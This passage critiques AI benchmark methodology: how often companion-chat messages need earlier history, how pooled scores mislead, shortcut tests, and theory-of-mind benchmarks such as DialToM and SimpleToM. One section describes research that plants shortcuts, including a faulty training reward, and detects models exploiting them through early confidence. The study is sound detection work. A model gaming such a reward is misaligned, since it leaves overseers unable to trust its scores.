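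The label is also doubtful for some of the 167 items marked as dependent on the history. In one that Behnam and colleagues print in full, the participant says they are going without make-up because, as they mentioned yesterday, they dislike cosmetics and don't own any. The reference reply only repeats those two facts, so it can be written from today's message without yesterday's.

### A ranking that reverses

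Pooling can also change which method looks best. Behnam and colleagues tested how often simple search methods found at least one needed message in five tries. The first column of figures covers every item with a recorded message, and the second covers only items that need something from outside the thread.

| Method | All 1,477 items | 404 items that need older material |
|---|---|---|
| Take the five latest messages | 95.9% | 2.2% |
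| Take the five best keyword matches | 23.6% | 24.8% |

Taking the latest messages scores four times as high as keyword search on the pooled items, but it almost never works on items that require an older message. Keyword search scores about the same whether or not an item requires one.

The reversal is real, but the pooled figure exaggerates it. A method that scored 100% on the 1,073 other items and 2.2% on these 404 would average only 73%, not the reported 95.9%. The reported figure apparently also counts a success when a method finds one of the recent messages recorded for an item that needs older material. Without those successes, using the latest messages would still score about three times as high as keyword search on the pooled items.

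### Calling the same messages "memories"

How a prompt presents old messages can matter as much as whether they are needed. The researchers gave the model the same ten keyword matches under two headings, "retrieved memories" and "earlier messages from this chat". On the 404 items that needed older material, the share of replies that brought up the past was 14 percentage points higher with "retrieved memories" than with the other heading. But it was also 10 points higher, at 61%, on messages that referred to nothing earlier, and 11 points higher on the opening messages of sessions.

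Behnam and colleagues attribute the difference to the heading, but they also changed the order. They sorted the "memories" by how well they matched and the "earlier messages" by time. They report that relabelling the last ten messages had no clear effect, but the headings in that test were "recent conversation" and "earlier messages from this chat", so they never tested the word "memories" on its own.

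This also affects the main result. The recorded messages appeared under "relevant memories" and the last three messages under "recent conversation", so the gain of 0.108 includes any effect of the heading. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate that effect from the effect of the messages themselves.

### How far the 3.4% can be trusted

Ten people who chose one companion app are a small and unusual group. Two of them account for 73% of all messages and for 28 of the 40 messages in the random sample that needed older material. Four of the ten wrote none of those 40 messages.

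The sample isn't proportional to message volume either. The heaviest user's chat contains 46% of all messages but provides only 24% of the sample. Weighting each person by chat size would raise the rate from 3.4% to about 4.3%, while weighting all ten people equally would lower it to about 2.3%.

Models assigned the labels, and mistakes matter more when a label is rare. If the procedure wrongly marked just 1% of ordinary messages as needing older material, more than a quarter of the marks would be false. Behnam and colleagues call 3.4% a lower bound because their checks can remove a reference to the past but never add one. It is a lower bound only if false marks are negligible, and the 25 items whose information was still in view suggest that the rate could be too high as well as too low. A search of the other messages gave 3.2%, and a second reading of that search gave 1.7%.

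The reply scores are also approximate. On a sample checked by a person, the scoring model gave the same score as the person for 77% of replies. When the two differed, the model's score was usually harsher, but the person's scores showed almost the same gain from the recorded messages.

### Is the final message complete without the rest?

Two studies of ordinary AI chats seem to contradict RealCompanion, because they suggest that earlier turns matter about half the time. Both examine whether a user's last message can stand in for the whole conversation, as it does when companies test AI systems by replaying single prompts. Both use a private commercial collection and PRISM, a public collection of chats between AI models and people from many countries.

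In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched users' messages for nine kinds of information, such as a budget, a place, a correction or a request for evidence. In 50.3% of 670 commercial conversations and 44.8% of 7,463 from PRISM, at least one kind appeared earlier but not in the final message. If someone asks for a light laptop, then sets a $900 budget and ends with "Which is better?", the budget is missing from the final message.

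The search used fixed word patterns, so it couldn't tell whether the missing information still mattered. It counted a user who abandoned a budget halfway through the same as one who kept it. The rate also depends heavily on conversation length. In the commercial collection, it was 36.5% for conversations with two user messages and 72.2% for those with five or more. The study didn't test any models' answers, so it shows what a final message leaves out but not whether the omission changes the answer.

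In a follow-up experiment reported in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini answer the final messages of 180 conversations, once with the whole conversation and once with the final message alone. GPT-5.5 judged whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do, for instance by recommending a different product or ignoring a stated limit. Differences in wording or detail didn't count. The answers differed that much in 68.5% of commercial conversations and 35.4% of PRISM conversations, or 44.7% overall when weighted by the size of each collection.

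Some of this difference may be chance, because the model wrote only one answer per condition and could have recommended something else on a second try. In a third condition, the model received the final message with a short summary of the earlier turns. Its answers were rated almost exactly as satisfying as those based on the whole conversation, yet 30.8% still differed materially from them, which hints at how much of the difference may be chance. Having the model answer twice from the whole conversation would have shown how often its answers differ when the input stays the same. The earlier turns clearly helped, since answers based on the whole conversation scored 3.80 out of 4 for satisfaction, against 3.31 for those based on the final message alone.

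### Why the rates are so far apart

The studies count different things:

| Study | What counts as needing earlier turns | Which messages | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behnam and colleagues | Refers to something outside the current thread | Random messages to a companion | 3.4% |
| *The Prompt Is Not the Query* | Lacks a kind of information given earlier | Final messages | 45% to 50% |
| *Beyond the Final Prompt* | Gets a materially different answer without any earlier turns | Final messages | 35% to 69% |

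The studies differ mainly in what they treat as history. Tannenbaum's studies remove everything before the final message, including the reply just above it. RealCompanion counts only what lies outside the current thread, so "Which is better?" would not count if it referred to laptops mentioned two messages earlier. If references within the thread counted too, RealCompanion's rate would be 89.7%, higher than either of Tannenbaum's. That would overstate need, though, because a message can refer to the previous turn and still get the same reply without it.

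Earlier work by Huang and colleagues falls between these definitions. In a sample of 150 chats, they found that 40% of later user messages referred to nothing before the latest exchange. The other 60% referred to something earlier, but the chats had only five to ten exchanges, so most of these references would probably still be within the thread by RealCompanion's definition.

The conversations also differ, since people asking an assistant for help often build up a request over several messages, while much of what people tell a companion is a greeting or news of their day. Tannenbaum's experiment also left out final messages that only acknowledged an answer or said goodbye, which tend to need little history.

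A rate of 3.4% therefore doesn't justify testing chatbots on single messages, and a rate of 45% doesn't show that chatbots need long-term memory. Tannenbaum's definition fits better for a benchmark of short dialogues like the one between Ana and Ben, but it still doesn't separate the last two turns from the older ones.

### Natural rates or extra history-dependent items

If a benchmark matches the natural rate of history-dependent items, its average score reflects what users would experience. It can also measure how often a system brings up the past when it shouldn't. But if that rate is 3.4%, a model that failed every history-dependent item and got all the others right would score 96.6%.

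Small subsets also make scores imprecise. With 40 history-dependent items, the margin of error on a model's accuracy is up to 15 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 385 such items, and finding that many by random sampling would require labelling more than 11,000 messages.

Many benchmark makers avoid this by writing items that need the history. Behnam and colleagues object that when every item needs it, *π* is 1 by design, so nobody can measure what a system does when it should ignore the history. Questions written for a benchmark may also be easier to handle than real messages. The strength of the best keyword match helped somewhat in predicting whether the history contained an answer to questions written about the same ten people, but it was barely better than chance at predicting whether real messages needed the history. Because these are different tasks, the comparison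 doesn't show how much of the gap comes from using written questions.

Among benchmarks with written items, the objection applies only to those in which every item needs the history. CHARP's easy dialogues, for example, don't need it. Some items written to need the history also turn out not to need it, such as the leaky version of the Ana item.

The best design is probably to include extra history-dependent items, keep a random sample alongside them, and report the two groups separately. Anyone who wants an everyday average can then restore the natural proportions:

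everyday score = *π* × score on items that need the history + (1 − *π*) × score on the rest

Suppose half of a benchmark's items need the history, and a model gets 60% of those right and 90% of the others. Its raw score is 75%. If 3.4% of items needed the history, as in RealCompanion, its everyday score would be 89%, and at a rate of 45% it would be 76.5%. The rate doesn't affect the 60% score on history-dependent items, which measures the intended inference. Tannenbaum's experiment applied the same kind of correction by drawing 90 conversations from each collection and weighting the results by the collections' sizes.

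The correction works only if the added items resemble the naturally occurring ones, and in RealCompanion they are not a perfect match. Of the 40 history-dependent messages in the random sample, 17 (about 43%) referred to something the companion had said or done, compared with 48 of the 364 (13%) that the researchers added. If models score higher or lower on such references than on others, each kind needs its own weight.

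## What a shortcut test says about a model's understanding

Suppose a simple program answers the leaky version of the Ana item by picking the option that contains the word "book". The program is evidence for only one of the four claims combined in the conclusion that a model with a high score on such items doesn't understand conversations.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A shortcut can solve the item | A rule, model or person finds the answer without the material that the intended inference requires |
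| This model used the shortcut | The model's answers follow the cue when the cue and the inference point to different options |
| This model cannot make the inference | The model fails on sound items without shortcuts, even when the format and instructions give it a fair chance |
| The model's score is too high by a stated number of points | The model's score on equally hard items that differ only in having no shortcut |

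The program supports the first claim, but a model could still have chosen the same option by inference. Even if the program had failed, the item might have a shortcut, since Feng and colleagues showed that some cues work only when a model is given two parts of the input together.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) draws a related distinction between matching people's behaviour and matching the computation behind it. Whether a model took a shortcut depends on the computation it used.

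### Having a shortcut and using it

SNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, has shortcuts, since a model can get about 70% of the pairs right from the second sentence alone. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model trained on both sentences relied on those shortcuts.

In one shortcut test, researchers took items that a model could solve from the second sentence alone or from short word sequences, and rewrote the first sentence to change the correct answer. In one item, the first sentence describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the second sentence, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the rewritten version, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the contradiction is gone. A model that looked only at the second sentence would give the same answer both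 times.

RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test and 73% on the rewritten SNLI items. It had learned to use the first sentence even though its training data often made that unnecessary. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but not proof.

The shortcuts may still have had some effect. Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but RoBERTa got only 42% right when the edit changed the answer from "neither" to "implied". Either the cues sometimes overrode the context or those edits were harder to judge.

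A model can also succeed on partial input by using real skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from exam-style questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. The researchers also read 180 explanations from three models. In some, the model relied on trivial cues, but in others it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When models guessed the question and then answered correctly, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly.

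Balepur and colleagues argue that a model's success without the question is not always a flaw. In a dialogue benchmark, it is still a flaw in the item, because a model that reconstructs a likely conversation from four options has shown some skill but hasn't shown that it can follow the conversation it was supposed to read. The result is some evidence against the claim that such a model can't reason.

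Replacing an answer option can test whether a model used a particular cue. In one example, the question asks what best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle.

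### What two average scores can show

Researchers often publish only average scores. Suppose a model scores 80% with the full history and 50% with only the local context. The share of items it gets right with the history but wrong without it is at least 30%, the difference between the two scores, and at most 50%, because the model gets only half of the items wrong without the history.

If *F* is the score with the full history and *L* the score with the local context, the limits are

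max(0, *F* − *L*) ≤ share right only with the full history ≤ min(*F*, 1 − *L*)

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the same limits for the probability that one event is both necessary and sufficient for another. They also showed that the two averages alone can't give a narrower range. The two extremes in this example are:

| | History never causes an error | History causes as many errors as possible |
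|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 50% | 30% |
| Right only with the full history | 30% | 50% |
| Right only with the local context | 0% | 20% |
| Wrong both ways | 20% | 0% |

If added history never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the share is exactly 30%. That assumption is risky because longer histories often cause models to make errors, as the M3Exam results suggest. A researcher who has the model's answer to every item can count the share directly instead of using the limits.

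Guessing affects even an exact count of the items that change from wrong to right when the model is given the full history. Suppose each item has four options and the model guesses whenever it can't infer the answer. A score of 50% with only the local context then means that it can infer a third of the answers, and a score of 80% with the full history means that it can infer about 73%. If it can still infer all the answers it could before, the history supplies the answer to 40% of the items. But the model will already have guessed a quarter of those correctly, so only 30% of all items change from wrong to right for this reason. Another 5% change because the model guesses wrong the first time and right the second, so the count would be 35% rather than 40%.

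The model also answers between 30% and 50% of the items correctly both with and without the history, and the scores don't show how. It may have used a shortcut in the local context both times, or it may have made the intended inference when it had the history and relied on the shortcut or a guess when it didn't. Some items may also need only the local context.

The items that the model answered correctly only with the history do not prove that it made an inference either, because an older turn may also contain a word that gives away the answer. Given the two scores, the intended inference could have produced all of the 80%, none of it, or anything in between.

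This makes it hard to say how much shortcuts inflate a score. Subtracting 50 from 80 doesn't give the model's "real" score. If the model made the inference on every item it got right, it would still score 80% without the shortcuts. If it used a local shortcut on every item it got right both ways and couldn't solve those items otherwise, its score could fall to 30%, apart from lucky guesses. The score could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 50 points too high, or more if the older turns also contain shortcuts.

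Measuring how much a shortcut inflates a model's score requires a second set of items that match the originals in everything but the shortcut. The training experiment on ExploreToM could not measure this because its comparison test, Hi-ToM, differed from ExploreToM in other ways too.

### DialToM and the missing dialogue

DialToM, published in April 2026, shows how hard it is to establish that a model can't make an inference. Yadav and colleagues had models read part of a conversation and pick the statement that best describes what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how much the speaker trusts the other person. They also gave models a forecasting task, in which a model sees only a mental-state profile and picks the next lines, so that it can't simply look for a continuation on the same topic as the conversation.

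| | Mental states, with the conversation | Next lines, from the mental states alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| Mistral 24B | 61–74% | 5–8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83% on the forecasting task across counselling, emotional support and persuasion. Nine of the other 13 models scored below 25% in all three settings. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can identify mental states but cannot use them for forecasting.

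The researchers also restored the missing context for 100 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 27.9% with only the mental states to 42.9% with a short summary of the conversation and 65.0% with the conversation itself. They interpreted this gain as confirmation that models exploit topic and wording when given the dialogue.

A rival interpretation is that the context is legitimate evidence. People predict what someone will say next partly from what that person has just said, and a list of mental states omits much of that. If Ana's profile listed only her wish to go to the coast and her disappointment, a reader would need the dialogue to learn that the missing car was the obstacle. Most dialogue benchmarks are meant to test this kind of inference.

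The rival reading fits the results better in two respects. Yadav and colleagues say that all four options are so close in topic that topic matching can't separate them. If so, topic matching can't explain the gain from restoring the conversation, although finer overlaps in wording might. The summary also added 15 points, though it was under 50 words long and so contained little of the original wording. As with the gain from context in RealCompanion, the average doesn't show which information produced the improvement. A paired test that changed one fact in the conversation would be more informative.

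GPT-5 and Mistral 24B scored only 22.5% and 15.8% with the full conversation, so missing context doesn't explain their failure. The researchers infer that these models lack the underlying ability. But we would expect the same scores if something else led the models to choose the distractors.

Another experiment suggests that the weaker models weren't ignoring the mental states. The researchers replaced the profiles with contradictory ones and added the option "None of the above". Mistral 24B chose it for 81% to 98% of the altered items, but for at most 1% of the unaltered ones. It could evidently detect when a profile fit none of the options, yet it chose a distractor over the real continuation when the profile was correct.

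#### The expert check

To show that the forecasting task is solvable, the researchers gave 20 counselling items to a professional counsellor, who got all 20 right. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the counsellor's accuracy is about 83%, because someone with a true accuracy of 83% would get 20 in a row right only 2.5% of the time (0.83^20 ≈ 0.025). This is good evidence that a specialist can solve most of the counselling items from the mental states alone, but the test didn't include items from the other two settings.

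A co-author experienced in assessing such dialogues got 16 of the same 20 items right, as did Gemini 3 Pro, so the results don't establish a gap between experts and the best model. Even the counsellor and Gemini 3 Pro had only four items that one got right and the other got wrong. If the two were equally good, all four would favour the same side by chance about one time in eight.

The experts also saw only items that had passed a strict filter. Professional verifiers checked 1,000 forecasting items, and the researchers kept 523. In counselling they kept 136 of 400, or 34%. Removing ambiguous items is sensible, but the number removed suggests that a mental-state profile often doesn't determine what people say next. The researchers' agreement scores were 0.24 to 0.37 for the real continuations and 0.57 to 0.92 for the distractors, so the verifiers found the real continuation harder to judge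 than the wrong ones.

The profiles may be unreliable. GPT-4o wrote them, and three lay readers who saw the conversations matched the answer key only about 27% of the time. When they erred, they nearly always chose the same wrong answer. Yadav and colleagues see this as a sign of well-made distractors, but it could also mean that the readers had a reasonable interpretation that was marked wrong in the answer key. The professional verifiers, however, accepted most of these items.

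DialToM therefore supports a narrower claim than the one it makes. Most of the tested models fail to choose correctly between these particular continuations, while at least one model and one counsellor succeed. It remains open whether the other models are unable to forecast from mental states. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, so nobody can repeat its result.

### Predicting a mental state and acting on it

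A model might make every inference on a benchmark correctly and still fail to use those inferences elsewhere. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. They argue that most benchmarks are broken because they test only prediction. This matters less for people, who normally take their predictions of others' behaviour into account when they act.

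In one example, Llama-2-70B plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who makes the same move for 100 rounds. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. A sensible player wins every round after the first few, while a player who chooses at random averages zero, a full point per round below a perfect score. Llama-2-70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 97% of the time, yet it fell 0.97 points per round below a perfect score, almost the same as random play. If it had chosen the winning move against each of its own predictions, it would have fallen only 0.05 points below.

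These were small or early models, and the best of them, Mixtral, fell short by 0.54. But the criticism has persisted, and the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes it as more fundamental than concerns about leaked test data and superficial cues.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a related gap using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

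| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Gu and colleagues give 50% as the chance level, but this is misleading for two of the three questions. Every story is about someone who lacks the key information, so the correct answer to the first question is always "no". The last question always describes what someone who doesn't know would sensibly do, so the correct answer is always that it was reasonable. A model that tends to give negative answers would score high on knowledge and low on judgement, even if it reasoned equally well about both. The stories need counterparts in which the person does know.

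The behaviour question is a choice between two actions, so this bias can't explain the drop there. GPT-4o's mistakes suggest that it often treats characters as if they knew everything in the story. In one example, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and GPT-4o predicts that a neighbour who sees only the toolbox will call animal control.

Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person knows raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. The model could evidently use this information but often didn't unprompted. This is a good reason not to conclude from a model's failure that it lacks the ability. However, the reminder does make the task easier by telling the model which fact matters.

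"Using a mental state" has a different meaning in the two benchmarks than in Riemer and colleagues' work. Yadav and colleagues call their forecasting task functional, but the model only predicts what someone else, such as a client or Mary, will do next, which Riemer and colleagues would call literal theory of mind. Even with every shortcut removed, neither benchmark would test whether a model adapts its own behaviour to another person.

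### When a low score understates ability

A shortcut can raise a model's score, but faults in a benchmark can lower it. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) checked three social reasoning benchmarks by hand. In SocialIQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, they found faults in 576 of the 1,954 items they examined. Some questions had several plausible answers, and others assigned an action to the wrong person.

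| Model | All 1,954 items | 1,378 items without faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% |
| o1-preview | 80% | 92% |

The scores imply that o1-preview got only about half of the faulty items right. Removing those items also reversed the ranking of o1-preview and GPT-4. People had scored 87% on the full set, so both models appeared worse than people before the removal and better afterwards. The comparison after the removal is unfair because nobody rescored the people on the smaller set.

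Scoring can also count good answers as wrong. In ToMi, 50 of the 600 questions had an incorrect answer key. In about 30% of the responses marked wrong, the model had named the right room, but the key listed a container in that room. On a corrected set, GPT-4 scored 85% instead of 70%.

Mousavi and colleagues found that small changes in wording could move scores a lot, and they suspect that some correct answers come from cues in the format. They don't conclude that models reason better than their scores suggest. Cleaning FauxPas-EAI, a set of stories about social blunders, raised GPT-4's score by only two points. A benchmark can contain both faulty items and shortcuts, so correcting for only one may make a score less accurate.

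Putting an otherwise easy problem in a dialogue can make it harder. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models the same travel problems, such as finding the last train that arrives before sunset, in two forms. In one, the model received only the problem and the data. In the other, it was a travel assistant in the middle of a conversation, with the same data already retrieved.

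Seven of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems, and all seven did clearly worse in dialogue. Putting the user's requests into a single message raised the dialogue scores, while spreading an isolated problem over several turns lowered the scores on those problems. Removing the assistant's search tools often helped as well. Telling the models to act as assistants hurt about half of them, perhaps because it made their answers shorter.

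The models in this study mostly had no separate reasoning phase. Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models are an obvious remedy, though a slow and costly one for live assistants. Their models also took part in the conversation, whereas most dialogue inference benchmarks present a finished conversation as text, so the penalty may be smaller on those benchmarks. A researcher could measure it by stating the facts needed for each item in a plain paragraph and comparing a model's score on the paragraphs with its score on the dialogues.

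### Early commitment to an answer

The models that Kartáč and colleagues tested often stated an answer first in their conversations and justified it afterwards. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that treats a similar pattern inside a model's reasoning as a sign of shortcut use. The method is based on the idea that a model working through a problem should become more certain as it goes, while a model with a shortcut may settle on an answer almost immediately.

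The method stops the written reasoning after each step and examines the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. If nearly all the probability is on one answer, the model has in effect committed to it. Plotting the model's confidence against the steps gives a curve, and a large area under the curve means the model committed early. The method doesn't require the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on maths and code problems with two small models. They planted shortcuts, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, or a training reward for any number divisible by 5. In the tests with hints, they counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. They measured how well early confidence separated shortcut responses from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the smaller model, scores ranged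 from 0.64 for code with an open hint to 0.93 for maths with the faulty reward.

A dialogue item seldom contains such a blatant hint. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model can also commit to an answer early without a planted hint, when surface features of the task suggest one. In those cases the model sometimes later mentioned the decisive fact and still didn't change its answer. This is closer to what would happen if a model saw "book" in the last turn of the Ana dialogue and stopped considering the other options.

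However, models also often commit early when nothing is wrong. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models across a range of tasks usually settled on an answer well before they stopped writing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found this especially on easier questions that mainly require recall. A model that commits early to an answer about Ana may have taken a shortcut, or the inference may have been easy for it.

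The pattern is not universal either. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to predict a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's final answer from its internal state a quarter of the way through its reasoning. The predictions were right 29.4% of the time, barely better than the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter. This is weak evidence because one of the study's controls failed.

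For a dialogue benchmark, comparing two versions of the same item would be more informative than setting one threshold for "too early". If a model commits to an answer immediately on the leaky Ana item, but only after working through the car and Leo's absence on the balanced one, the wording of the options is probably the reason. If it commits equally early on both and gets both right, the inference may be easy for it.
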